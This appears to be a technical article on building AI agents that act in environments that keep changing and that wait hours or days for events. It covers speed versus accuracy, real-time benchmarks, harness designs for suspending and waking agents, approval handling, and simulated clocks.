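$$r = \sum_t \mathcal{R}(a_{t+\Delta_t} \mid \mathcal{E}_{t+\Delta_t})$$

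The agent observes the environment $\mathcal{E}$ at time $t$ and finishes choosing its action $a$ after a delay of $\Delta_t$. The reward depends on the environment's state at $t + \Delta_t$, which the agent has not seen.

### When a worse but faster policy wins

Suppose, as in the rule for rechecking, that changes arrive at random, on average once every $T$ seconds. An action works only if it was the right choice and the situation is still the same. If $q(\tau)$ is the probability of choosing correctly after $\tau$ seconds of thought, the action works with probability

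$$P = q(\tau)\, e^{-\tau/T}$$

The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 4 s | 20 s |
| Choice is right for the situation observed | 70% | 95% |
| Action works if the situation changes every 30 s | 61% | 49% |
| Action works if the situation changes every 120 s | 68% | 80% |

The two policies are equally good when changes come every 52 seconds on average. More generally, another second of thought is worthwhile only if it raises $q$ by more than $1/T$ of its current value. With changes every 30 seconds, for example, it would have to raise $q$ from 70% to at least 72.3%.

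The fast policy can also make more attempts, 15 a minute against the slow policy's 3. Even with changes every 120 seconds, it succeeds about ten times a minute, while the slow policy succeeds two or three times. But the fast policy also fails about five times a minute, and the slow policy less than once. If the penalty for a failure is more than 1.8 times the reward for a success, the slow policy scores higher overall.

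The same formula applies to slower work. Suppose a project requires every change to pass its tests against the latest shared code, and other developers merge something every 30 minutes on average. The shared code stays unchanged during a 25-minute CI run only 43% of the time, so the agent would need 2.3 runs on average. If the agent ran only the most relevant tests and they took five minutes, the code would stay unchanged 85% of the time.

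An agent has to do more than think for the right length of time. In an example from *Realtime-Bench* (2026), an agent buying a ticket also has to judge whether the availability it saw is still current, and whether to buy now or wait for more tickets to go on sale.

### Adding the pending action to the state

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the theory for agents that take exactly one time step to choose an action. Let $p$ be the probability of the next state and $\pi$ the agent's policy. In the usual synchronous model, which they call turn-based, the next state depends only on the current one:

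$$\kappa(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \int_A p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\, \pi(a \mid s_t)\, da$$

In the real-time model, the environment moves on under the previous action $a_t$ while the agent computes the next one:

$$\kappa(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The state $s_t$ alone no longer determines what is likely to happen next. If a self-driving car's policy receives the car's position and speed, but not the steering command it has just sent, it may correct the same error twice. Ramstedt and Pal therefore add the pending action to the state, giving the pair $(s_t, a_t)$. They prove that a policy behaves the same in this enlarged turn-based environment as it does in the original environment run in real time. This setup is also mathematically the same as a one-step delay, so existing learning methods still apply.

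But those methods learn more slowly because a new action affects the reward only one step later. In tests on simulated robots, Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, did worse in real time than with a paused environment. Ramstedt and Pal's algorithm, which uses the fact that the pending action passes unchanged into the next state, learned faster in real time and reached higher scores.

A language model may need many steps for one decision and few for the next. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) extends the theory to this case by letting the agent choose how many steps to use.

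For an agent with a harness, a prompt that lists unfinished actions is the equivalent of the enlarged state. Suppose restoring the previous version takes a minute. If the agent checks the server after 30 seconds and sees only that the errors continue, it may roll back one more version. A line in the prompt such as "rollback to 4f2c91 started at 16:57, not finished" should prevent this.

### Reactive and planning agents

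Wen and colleagues tested language models in three games that advance even if the model has not chosen a move. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear, and its growing body can trap it. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a scripted partner. The game advances after the model generates a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If no move is ready, the agent continues in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and stands still in Overcooked.

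The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose one move per step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that could think across several steps and then produce a sequence of moves. In another version, R1 wrote a program that chose the moves.

AgileThinker, designed by Wen and colleagues, runs a planning model and a reactive model in parallel threads. The planning thread reasons continuously about a snapshot of the game. Near the end of each step, the reactive thread reads the latest state and the planning thread's unfinished reasoning, then picks a move. In one Snake game, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent identified the trap, but it was still reasoning about an old position and ran into a wall. AgileThinker used its planning thread's warning in time and headed for a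 safer apple.

The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result in any run.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Program written by R1 | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The planning agent did best when the game was slow, but its score dropped sharply when the game sped up from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens per step. The reactive agent's score didn't change with speed, but it fell as games got harder. At 8,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.89 in easy games and 0.15 in hard ones (with longer roads, more obstacles or a longer kitchen counter), while AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

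Two models running in parallel use more computing power than one, which could by itself explain the advantage. When Wen and colleagues made the threads take turns on the same budget, the average at medium difficulty was still 0.72, compared with 0.77 in parallel. The advantage also held with a real clock, but each step lasted six minutes, about the time DeepSeek's servers needed for 8,000 tokens.

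AgileThinker's second thread apparently adds little when there is hardly any time to think. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard games at 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.39 and the plain reactive agent 0.42.

### Speed and quality in trading and fighting

Kang and colleagues worked with much shorter times, using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. They also varied the number of bits used to store each weight, since fewer bits make a model faster but less accurate. In their trading simulation, faster agents got better prices whenever a brief gap opened between buying and selling prices. The models also played each other in the fighting game Street Fighter, with results summarised as Elo ratings, where a higher rating means more wins.

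| Task | Model size (billions of parameters) | Average bits | Time per decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.2% daily gain |
| Trading | 14 | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.5% daily gain |
| Trading | 7 | 16 | 619 ms | 3.3% daily loss |
| Trading | 7 | 8 | 394 ms | 12.9% daily loss |
| Street Fighter | 7 | 8 | 394 ms | Elo −0.44 |
| Street Fighter | 3 | 8 | 222 ms | Elo 2.19 |
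| Street Fighter | 3 | 6.8 | 195 ms | Elo 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 | 8 | 142 ms | Elo −1.25 |

In trading, the largest model performed best even though it was the slowest, and speeding it up improved its results further, but speeding up the 7-billion-parameter model increased its losses. Kang and colleagues suggest that speed does not help when the decisions are poor. This fits the earlier calculation, since a bad trade loses money and making bad trades faster loses more.

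A poor move does much less harm in Street Fighter, so a small model can win. The smallest model still lost because its choices were too poor. Deciding in 142 milliseconds gave it no advantage, because the game accepts only about one action every 200 milliseconds.

Both tests are narrow. The trading simulation replayed a single day of prices for two companies, so the daily gains don't predict what such an agent would earn. Kang and colleagues also report only the best compression setting for each model. In the Street Fighter tests, that setting won 80% of its 40 matches against the uncompressed model, compared with 72.5% for ordinary 8-bit storage, a difference of three wins.

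### Results with newer models

Newer models still do much worse when a game doesn't pause while they think. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) generated 100 small real-time games and ran each with and without pauses. GPT-6 Astra passed 75% with pauses and 9% in real time. Only the timing differed, so most of the real-time failures come from the time Astra takes. Astra ran at a very high reasoning setting, though, and its score might have dropped less at a lower one. Training may also help, as it did for Schneider and colleagues' small model.

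The table shows the average scores of models of different speeds in *ROAR*'s shooter games when the game waited for each decision, and when it advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds.

| Model | Median time per decision | Game waits | 250 ms | 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
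| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Gemini lost half its score at 250 milliseconds per step, when the game advanced about 13 times during a typical decision. It was still the best model at every speed. The two small models scored almost nothing, even though they could usually decide within one step. Scores fell most in games that required cooperation, where Gemini's dropped from 0.78 to 0.13 and then 0.04.

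*OmniGameArena* (2026) found something similar when it counted each model's thinking time against the game clock. GPT-5.5 took about 16 seconds per decision and its rivals took 4 to 7, yet GPT-5.5 still had the highest average win rate in the two-player game. In solo play, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the clock, and only GPT-5.5 got worse. So a faster model isn't necessarily the better choice when the world keeps moving. It first has to be good enough at the task, and the small models weren't good enough at these games.

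### Timed tasks in a simulated home

Many real tasks depend on timing but don't require quick reactions. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated home with 39 devices, adapted from the earlier SimuHome benchmark. The home is asynchronous and has its own clock. An agent can operate a device immediately, schedule a sequence of actions for later, or cancel a sequence that has not yet run. A task may require the agent to let a device run for a set period, or to cancel a scheduled action that has become unsafe.

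Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the timing criteria in 10 of the 15 tasks that had them. Codex did so in 8 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and in 8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few tasks, a difference of two isn't enough to tell which agent is better. Timing failures are hard to see in the overall scores on the home tasks, because timing counts for 20 points there, against 45 for the outcome and 25 for safety. Codex with Sol scored 95% overall on those tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 94%.

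Agents in Claude Code and Codex usually scheduled the actions, but then a device was not in the required state at a later checkpoint, or the room had not reached the target range by the deadline. In the Hermes harness, some agents never scheduled the necessary actions. In the Pi harness, errors in requests to the model also interrupted some runs.

Suppose a bedroom is at 17 degrees and must reach 21 by 22:00, and the heater adds one degree every ten minutes. If an agent schedules the heater for 21:30, it gets a confirmation and the heater starts on time, but the room is only at 20 degrees at 22:00. The agent should work backwards from the deadline. Four degrees take 40 minutes, so the heater must start by 21:20, and the agent should schedule it earlier than that to leave time for a fault. It should then check that the action appears in the list of pending actions, and set a wakeup for ten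 minutes after the start so that it can read the temperature while there is still time to switch on a second heater.

One correction may not be enough if the world keeps moving. In a building task with simulated robot arms in the same benchmark, the lower part of a structure drifted by about four millimetres. Astra corrected the position once, then kept using that estimate as the structure continued to drift.

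### Choosing a design

A small, fast model suits tasks where choices are simple and mistakes do little harm. Developers should first measure how often its actions succeed with the environment running at real speed, because ranking models by their accuracy with the clock paused can give the wrong order. Compressing a larger model is a middle option. The 14-billion-parameter trading model did best with a fifth of its layers at four bits and earned nothing when that share rose to three fifths.

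Capping the reasoning needs only one model and works when the cap is high enough. On Freeway, Wen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget equal to the length of a step. It scored 0.93 at 32,000 tokens and 0.76 at 16,000, but 0.09 at 8,000, below the 0.12 it scored with no reasoning. The model often exceeded its budget. R1 averaged 0.01 when cut off at 4,000 tokens, because it had rarely reached a move by then and the game applied the default. A harness could prompt the model for a provisional action first and let it improve that action in the remaining time, though none of these studies tested this.

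Running separate planning and reactive threads is the best-supported choice for tasks that are both difficult and fast. *The World Won't Wait* also argues for separating deliberation from execution. The reactive thread needs enough time to read the plan. AgileThinker did best when that thread had about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games, and did poorly when it had 500. This design was harder to use with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which did not expose their raw reasoning when Wen and colleagues ran their tests. With Gemini, the reactive thread could read only finished plans, and the two threads together scored 0.31 on Freeway at 8,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.25 for planning alone.

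Interruptible reasoning would let a single model stop when something important changes, instead of finishing a plan for a situation that no longer exists. AgileThinker comes close because it acts on unfinished reasoning, but its planning thread does not stop when new information arrives. The main risk of interruption is that the agent never finishes a plan. If events arrive every 30 seconds on average and a plan needs a minute of thought, only 14% of plans would finish without an interruption. The harness should therefore interrupt only for events that could change the decision, and let the model continue from its earlier reasoning.

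Agents can also write code that reacts for them. Aggarwal and Welleck saw the strongest agents do this when they could, which avoided having to perceive and act in real time. It works if the agent can predict what will happen. R1's programs scored up to 0.96 in Freeway, where a simple search finds the safe route, but at most 0.23 at medium difficulty in Snake.

For the demonstration at 17:00, code is probably the best choice. After the deployment, the agent can start a script that requests a page from the test server every five seconds and restores the previous version after three failed requests in a row. The old version still has the bug, but the server works again soon after the rollback starts. The script then wakes the model, which can take as long as it needs to read the logs.

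## Keeping an agent running for hours or days

The reviewer's reply comes sixteen hours after the agent asked for it. By then, the developer may have closed the laptop that ran the agent, or the cloud platform may have restarted the server. For the agent to resume, the harness has to store a record outside its own process of what the agent is waiting for and everything it needs to continue.

### Suspending the agent and calling it back

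*FAME* (Kollorath, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes such a harness built on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that runs a function on request and bills only for its running time. Lambda stops any function still running after 15 minutes. In the paper's longest workflow, an agent writes machine-learning code and sends it to a separate sandbox, where training takes minutes to hours. An orchestrator, the program that decides when to call the agent, also has to wait.

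FAME suspends both the agent's function and the orchestrator while they wait. When the sandbox accepts a job, it returns a task ID. FAME saves the agent's state, including the pending tool call and the step at which to continue, in cloud storage under that ID, and the function exits. When the sandbox finishes, it sends the result and the ID to the function's web address, which starts the function again. The function loads the saved state, adds the result and continues from the stored step. The orchestrator does the same while it waits for the agent.

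The table applies these steps to the overnight review.

| Step | FAME | Overnight review |
|---|---|---|
| Register the wait | Sandbox accepts the job and returns a task ID | Harness stores the pull request number, the commit, the session ID and a deadline in a database |
| Save state | State, pending call and next step go to cloud storage | Harness saves the conversation and a short note |
| Release the process | Function exits | Agent ends its turn and the harness shuts the session down |
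| Receive the event | Sandbox calls the function's web address | Code-hosting service sends a notification |
| Find the agent | Task ID identifies the saved state | Pull request number identifies the stored wait |
| Restore and recheck | Function loads the state and adds the result | Harness loads the state and adds the current time and any new commits |
| Continue | Agent resumes at the stored step | Agent makes the reviewer's change |

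The review needs to be checked again because other developers may have changed the shared code overnight. FAME's sandbox runs the agent's own code, so the saved state is presumably still correct when the result arrives.

Kollorath and colleagues tested the design on two machine-learning tasks. When the agent's function waited for the sandbox instead of suspending, it hit the 15-minute limit in 3 of 10 rounds on one task and 2 of 3 on the other. With FAME, every round finished. On the first task, an always-on virtual machine and AWS's managed agent service also finished, but their infrastructure cost 35 to 81 times as much as FAME's. An operator's whole bill would probably fall by much less, because the model accounted for 61 to 94% of the total cost in the paper's shorter workflows.

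AWS's own tool for long waits, Durable Functions, also avoided the timeouts. It records the result of each completed operation. After a wait, it reruns the program and uses the recorded results to skip completed work. FAME saves state only where a long wait begins, which made it about four times cheaper than Durable Functions for the agent and between 2.7 and 8.2 times cheaper for the orchestrator.

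Rerunning a program is risky if some of its steps have outside effects. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that write their own control program. Each turn's program contains the text of all earlier turns, so running it naively would repeat every earlier tool call. O'Connor's language lets only the last expression act on the outside world and treats the earlier ones as plain data.

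The same problem arises if the harness crashes after starting a deployment but before recording that it did, because the restored agent would then deploy again. If the server supports unique request keys, the harness can attach one so that the server recognises a repeat and ignores it. Without such a key, the agent has to check the state of the deployment before trying again, as it would after a broken connection.

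### What can wake the agent

Something outside the session has to detect the event and start a new turn. A webhook is a web request that a service sends when an event occurs. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for messages between agents. A durable-execution engine, such as Temporal, saves a program's progress so the program can continue after a restart.

| Means | How it wakes the agent | Main weakness |
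|---|---|---|
| Timer | A scheduler starts a turn at a set time | The agent learns of the event late |
| Webhook | The service sends a request when the event happens | Something must be listening at that moment |
| MCP task | A long tool call returns an ID, which the harness uses to get the status and the result | Without a callback, the harness has to keep asking |
| A2A notification | Another agent sends updates to an address the harness supplied | Both sides must support it |
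| Durable-execution engine | The engine continues the program when a timer or event fires | Repeating a step must be safe |

Timers are the easiest to set up, because they need nothing from other services. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent* quotes OpenAI as saying that Codex can schedule its own future work and wake itself, "potentially across days or weeks". ChatGPT's scheduled tasks run at most once an hour, according to *ChatGPT Pulse Is Dying As Scheduled Tasks Become The New Hub*. A task that checks for the review on the hour would therefore find the 09:12 reply at 10:00.

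A webhook arrives within seconds, but a sleeping laptop can't receive it. A small always-on service should therefore accept the webhook, write the event to a database and only then start the agent. If it started the agent first and the agent crashed, the event would be lost.

Hunt and colleagues argue that a protocol like A2A defines the message but not what happens in the hours between a request and its answer. This slightly understates what A2A provides, since a client can register an address for later updates, but the client must still store what it was waiting for. Hunt and colleagues also argue that a durable-execution engine needs its steps in advance, while an agent works them out as it goes. This is less of a limitation than it seems, because the engine's program can be the agent loop itself, with the model choosing each tool call at run time.

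Developers can also leave all this to a provider. In September 2026, OpenAI released a hosted version of the Codex harness in public beta. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), the infrastructure keeps agents running reliably for days and lets them save intermediate results.

Events can also arrive while the agent is busy. Claude Code holds a scheduled prompt until the current turn ends. The Agent Board, Corvic's shared task list from the cost comparison, lets the running tool calls finish, then ends the turn and starts a new one with the notification. If the reviewer writes "don't deploy yet" while the agent is preparing a deployment, this difference could determine whether the deployment goes ahead.

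### How wakeups get lost

Suppose the colleague replies at 16:55, while the agent is still writing its closing message. The harness hasn't registered the wait yet, so it discards the notification, an error programmers call a lost wakeup. It then registers a wait for a reply that has already arrived, and the agent sleeps until somebody notices.

The remedy is to register the wait, then read the review status once more before ending the turn. The status will show any reply that came before the check, and the registered wait will catch any later one. On the Agent Board, a model called the Board Keeper does this check for the agent. Whenever an agent registers a wait, the Board Keeper rereads the board and posts any matching event it already has information about.

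A callback design like FAME's has a similar gap. The task ID comes from the sandbox, so the harness can save the agent's state only after the job has started. A job that fails within a second could call back before the harness has saved that state. The receiver should keep any callback it can't match and try to match it again shortly afterwards.

Events can also arrive twice. A service that gets no confirmation may send its webhook again, and two copies of the agent could then make the reviewer's change at the same time. Many services give each delivery an ID, so the receiver can store the IDs it has seen and ignore repeats. The Board Keeper uses a looser check and skips a task whose text already mentions the event. The board also never notifies an agent of its own posts. Pull requests need the same precaution, because an agent that wakes on every new comment would otherwise wake itself each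 time it replied.

Timers fail when the scheduler isn't running. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's session tasks run only while the session is open and idle. If the developer closes the terminal at 18:00, the one-time fallback check planned for 09:30 doesn't run. When the developer resumes the session at 10:00, Claude Code restores the scheduled tasks except for one-time tasks whose time has passed, so the check never happens.

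A recurring check would resume with the session, but Claude Code doesn't make up the runs it missed. This is reasonable for a status check, since sixteen late checks would all return the same result. The agent can still face a further wait until the next scheduled run, so a developer who resumes a session should ask for one immediate check of everything the agent was waiting for.

Recurring tasks also expire seven days after creation, with one final run. If the reviewer is away for two weeks, the checks stop a week before she returns. Anthropic recommends its cloud or desktop schedulers for tasks that must run longer. Cloud tasks run even when the developer's machine is off.

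Background processes don't survive a restart either. Claude Code doesn't restart background commands or monitors when a user resumes a session. If the session crashes at 16:10 and the developer resumes it at 16:20, the history still contains the message confirming that the CI watcher started, so the agent has reason to believe the watcher is still running. On resuming, the harness should give the agent a list of the processes that are still running. The agent can then restart the watcher, which is safe because the watcher only reads the CI status.

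The `/loop` command has the same weakness when the model chooses its own intervals. After an ordinary resume, the user has to start the loop again. In a background session, the loop stops if its next wakeup comes due while the process is down. Claude Code then adds a notice to the transcript, and the loop stays stopped until the user replies, so a crash at midnight can halt the work until morning.

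A dead worker can also look like one that has finished. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 tasks that an agent on a live board had delegated to other agents. Three had ended in errors, but the board listed them as done because the system marked a task as done whenever its worker stopped. The tasks came from a single deployment that the researchers ran themselves, so the count can't be used to estimate how often this happens in general. If the system instead fails to detect that a worker has died, the task stays "in progress" and the agent that delegated it waits forever. Setting a deadline on every wait limits how long the agent can be stuck.

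Finally, an agent may write "I'll let you know when she replies" and end its turn with no timer, watcher or webhook to wake it. On the Agent Board, the only difference between a waiting agent and a finished one is a registered wait. So if the closing message promises further work and the agent has no registered wait, the harness should return the message and ask the agent to set one up or withdraw the promise.

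Claude Code does something similar for loops. If a round ends without scheduling the next one or stopping the loop, Claude Code schedules one more wakeup for about 20 minutes later. If the round after that wakeup doesn't schedule another, the loop ends.

Newer models may need such safeguards less. In three simple games, O'Connor had agents start other agents and collect their answers later. GPT-5.4 did this correctly in 9 of 24 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. The agents had to write in O'Connor's own programming language, though, so some failures may have come from the language rather than the waiting.

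A report can also go unread. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can send notifications about scheduled tasks only after the user grants permission. A user who hasn't granted it can still see each task's latest result, run history and next run, and look for missed runs, on a page described in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks*.

### Finding the agent that was waiting

The notification about the review includes the pull request number, so the harness can find the right agent by matching that number exactly. Exact matching doesn't work if the agent described its condition only in words, such as "continue when the customer records have their extra fields", and the event is called "CRM enrichment finished". On the Agent Board, the Board Keeper reads the descriptions and decides which agents to wake.

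Hunt and colleagues tested this with a small language model on 300 artificial boards, each with four to seven waiting tasks. Every board included a near miss, such as one task waiting for the run that adds data to customer records and another waiting for the run that removes duplicates. On 50 of the boards, no task was waiting for the event. For comparison, a simple program chose every task that shared enough words with the event.

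| | Correct wakeups out of 250 | Missed | False wakeups on the 50 boards without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 241 | 9 | 0 |
| Shared words | 118 | 132 | 3 |

The model never woke the wrong agent on any board. In all nine misses, it returned an empty list, and the researchers didn't investigate why. A miss rate of 3.6% is higher than it sounds. If misses are independent, an agent that waits 20 times during a project will miss at least one event with probability

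$$1 - 0.964^{20} \approx 0.52$$

If the harness misses an event that should wake the agent, a fallback timer wakes it later. A false wakeup wastes only one turn, so the harness should wake the agent when the match is uncertain.

The boards were easy, with at most seven waiting tasks and descriptions that named the job. The word-matching program is also a weak baseline, because matching on a job ID written into each task would have found the right one every time. A harness should match by ID wherever one exists and use a model only for conditions that have no ID.

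### Resuming from a note

When the agent resumes, it can reread its whole history or start from a short note it wrote before stopping. Hunt and colleagues compared the two in a simulated database migration. The agent moved 10, 50 or 200 tables one at a time and discovered during the migration that it had to keep using a particular setting. It then started a job lasting several hours and ended its turn. When it resumed, it had to give the job ID, the number of tables moved, the next table and the setting. The results table shows how many of 20 runs got all four right.

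| Agent resumed from | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Note with content of its own choice | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Note written from a list of the four facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Vague note, or none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a list, the agent left out more as its history grew. In 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, the note was missing only the number of tables moved. The agent left that answer blank instead of inventing one, so the gap was at least visible.

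With 200 tables, the prompt for resuming was 639 tokens long with the complete note and 8,308 with the full history. Writing the note also used tokens, so the total for one wait was higher with the note (10,978) than with the full history (9,401). By these figures, an agent that could reuse the note would save tokens from the second use onwards.

The test was generous to the note, because the researchers knew exactly which four facts the agent would need. In real work, the reviewer may ask why the agent rejected an alternative, and the note may not cover that. It is safer to save the full history as well and have the note say where it is. For the overnight review, a note could look like this:

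```
Waiting for:  review of pull request 123, commit 7d03ae
Asked:        Monday 16:55, UTC-7
Wake on:      review event, or timer at 09:30 Tuesday
Done:         CI passed for 7d03ae; 7d03ae is live on the test
              server (read from its status page, Monday 16:52)
Running:      nothing
If approved:  read the approval again, compare the shared branch
              with Monday's version, then merge
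If changes:   make them, push, wait for CI, ask for a new review
If no reply:  follow the reminder schedule
Not allowed:  production deployment
History:      session 8c1f, saved in full
```

The harness can fill in the IDs and times from its own records, but the agent has to write the plan for each outcome. A template that requires all of these lines serves the same purpose as the list in the experiment.

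### Waiting for a person

Stopping uses no more resources for a long wait than for a short one, so an agent can wait for a person to reply. But the person may not answer, or may answer a slightly different question.

Hunt and colleagues recommend writing the agent's request for someone who hasn't read its conversation, and including what the agent has decided, what is blocked and what answer would unblock it. For example, a colleague who receives only "Please review" has to work out what the agent needs, but can give a usable one-word answer to "Please approve or reject commit 7d03ae, which fixes the login bug; I can't merge it without your approval."

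If no answer comes, the agent needs a schedule. The times here are only an illustration:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Monday 16:55 | Ask for the review |
| Tuesday 13:00 | Send one reminder in the same thread |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Ask a second reviewer, and tell the developer who assigned the task |
| Friday 16:00 | Stop, leave the pull request open and report that nobody has reviewed it |

A reminder on Monday evening would be too early, since many reviews take until the next day. The agent should also read the thread just before each reminder, in case the reply has arrived and the notification got lost.

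Silence should never count as approval for a merge, a payment or anything else that is hard to undo, because the reviewer may be ill or may never have seen the message. For small, reversible steps, the developer can set a default in advance, such as "restart the test server at noon unless someone objects". The agent shouldn't set one itself by writing "I'll merge tomorrow if I don't hear from you", because nobody with the authority has agreed to it. The prompt that `/loop` uses when the user supplies none has a similar limit. According to Anthropic, the agent may push or delete only to continue something already authorised in the transcript.

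Even a clear approval can stop applying when the code changes or time passes. Approval of commit 7d03ae doesn't cover a later commit, and permission to deploy before Monday's demonstration doesn't cover a deployment on Thursday. The approval request should therefore name the action, the version and an end time, and the deployment tool should block any deployment outside those limits.

The agent also shouldn't rely on its memory of an approval. Du and colleagues make it a design principle for scientific instruments that a remembered approval must not replace the authorization record. For the pull request, the agent should read the approval from the code-hosting service immediately before merging. It can then also see whether the reviewer withdrew the approval overnight, or wrote something like "looks good once you rename the function", which the agent may have hastily summarized as "approved".

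### Always-on products

In 2026, several companies released agents that keep working when the user closes the app. Hunt and colleagues, whose company builds a different kind of system, describe three of them, including SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Meta's Muse. Grok Bot, released in August, is a group of named agents that share a cloud computer and request the user's approval before important steps. Muse, released in September, gives each user a virtual machine, on which a separate agent called Sentinel must approve everything sent to the internet.

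OpenAI announced dots, its always-on personal agents, on 29 September. Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) reports that a dot can react to events, for instance by investigating a bug as soon as someone mentions it in Slack. When it has no assigned work, it does background research through read-only connections. It can also message the user with progress, questions or decisions, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

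Dots come with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask. Users can add rules that allow an action, require approval for it or block it. In OpenAI's example, a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

Vesti.bg's *OpenAI пуска dots* reports that resetting a dot deletes its scheduled tasks, conversations and memories. A user who resets a misbehaving dot therefore also cancels any check scheduled for the next morning. Users can pause a dot instead. Work that a dot does through Codex or ChatGPT Work counts towards the user's usage limits, so a dot could presumably wake on time but be unable to act. The system posts a notice on the Agent Board when an account runs out of quota, so the user can at least see why nothing is happening.

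Hunt and colleagues object that a permanent computer keeps an agent available but doesn't record which agent is waiting for what, or who agreed to it. Such a record matters more once several agents hand work to each other. They also argue that keeping agents running while they wait is expensive, citing a press report that about a hundred persistent agents cost one account over a million dollars a month. No vendor has confirmed that figure, and much of the money may well have paid for work rather than waiting. The objection also favors the product their company builds.

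There is little independent evidence of how well these products perform. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that Dots stumbled a few times in OpenAI's live demonstrations. It also cites an estimate of 2.8 million Muse downloads in two weeks, which measures interest rather than reliability. OpenAI warns that dots make mistakes and advises users to review important work.

Hunt and colleagues have proposed WaitBench, a benchmark that would measure missed wakeups, duplicate wakeups, and failures that nobody notices before a deadline. They have tried only three of its nine groups of tests, all in simulation and none on a commercial product.

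A prospective user can learn something about an agent from a few trials over two or three nights. The user can ask the agent to wait for a reply, then send the reply before the agent has finished confirming the request. Another trial is to send the same message twice and look for duplicate work. The user can also schedule a task, pause the agent until after the task was due, and see whether it mentions the missed run. A fourth trial is to give the agent an approval, withdraw it before the agent acts, and check whether the agent goes ahead.

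## Building an environment with its own clock

One user can test an agent over two or three nights, but a developer who wants to run a thousand such tests needs a faster method. In a simulated environment, a program controls the clock, so a night's wait can pass in milliseconds. Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE), released in September 2025, is a platform for building such environments. Meta used it to build Gaia2, a benchmark in which agents act as assistants on a simulated smartphone.

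### The parts of the simulator

The simulator first needs a state, which is everything true in its world at a given moment. ARE divides the state into apps, such as email, a calendar and a shop, each with its own data and tools. Developers label a tool "write" if it changes the state and "read" if it doesn't.

Everything that happens in ARE is an event, whether the agent sends an email or a friend replies to it. ARE keeps future events in a queue sorted by time. Some have a fixed time, while others depend on earlier events. For example, a CI result may be due 25 minutes after the agent opens a pull request. ARE stores these dependencies as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows lead from each event to those that must come after it and never form a loop. An event with two predecessors can happen only after both have happened.

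A notification policy determines which events the agent learns about without looking. On ARE's lowest setting, the agent receives only the user's messages. The medium setting, which Gaia2 uses, adds new emails, chat messages, calendar changes and updates to orders and taxi rides. The highest setting reports everything, including new products in the shop.

The agent also needs a way to let time pass. ARE has one tool that waits for a set duration and another that waits for the next notification. Without such a tool, an agent with nothing to do has to make pointless calls, as in *AsyncTool*.

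The core of such a simulator is short. This is a simplified version:

```
def advance(to):
    while queue and queue[0].due <= to:
        event = pop_first(queue)
        clock = event.due
        apply(event)                # change the state, log, queue follow-ups
        if policy(event): inbox.append(event)
    clock = to

def step():
    output = model(history + take(inbox))   # the clock stands still
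    advance(clock + charge(output))         # thinking time passes
    history.append(run(output.call))        # the call meets the new state

def wait(limit):
    end = clock + limit
    while not inbox and queue and queue[0].due <= end:
        advance(queue[0].due)
    if not inbox: advance(end)
```

The lines in `step` are ordered so that events that fall within the thinking time change the state before the tool call runs, which means the agent may act on a situation it hasn't seen. The `wait` function returns at once if a notification arrived while the model was thinking, which prevents the lost wakeups described earlier. Events due at the same moment need a fixed order, such as the order in which they were created, or two runs of the same scenario could differ.

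### Which clock to use

An environment can use the wall clock, a scaled clock that runs faster by a constant factor, or a simulated clock that jumps to the next event. The table compares them for the pull request example, which runs from 16:00 to 09:12 the next day.

| | Wall clock | Scaled clock, 60 times faster | Clock that jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real duration | 17 hours 12 minutes | 17 minutes | About a minute |
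| 20 seconds of thought count as | 20 seconds | 20 minutes | Whatever the designer charges |
| Realism | Real services with real delays | Distorts anything that runs at its own speed | Depends on the delays the designer puts in |
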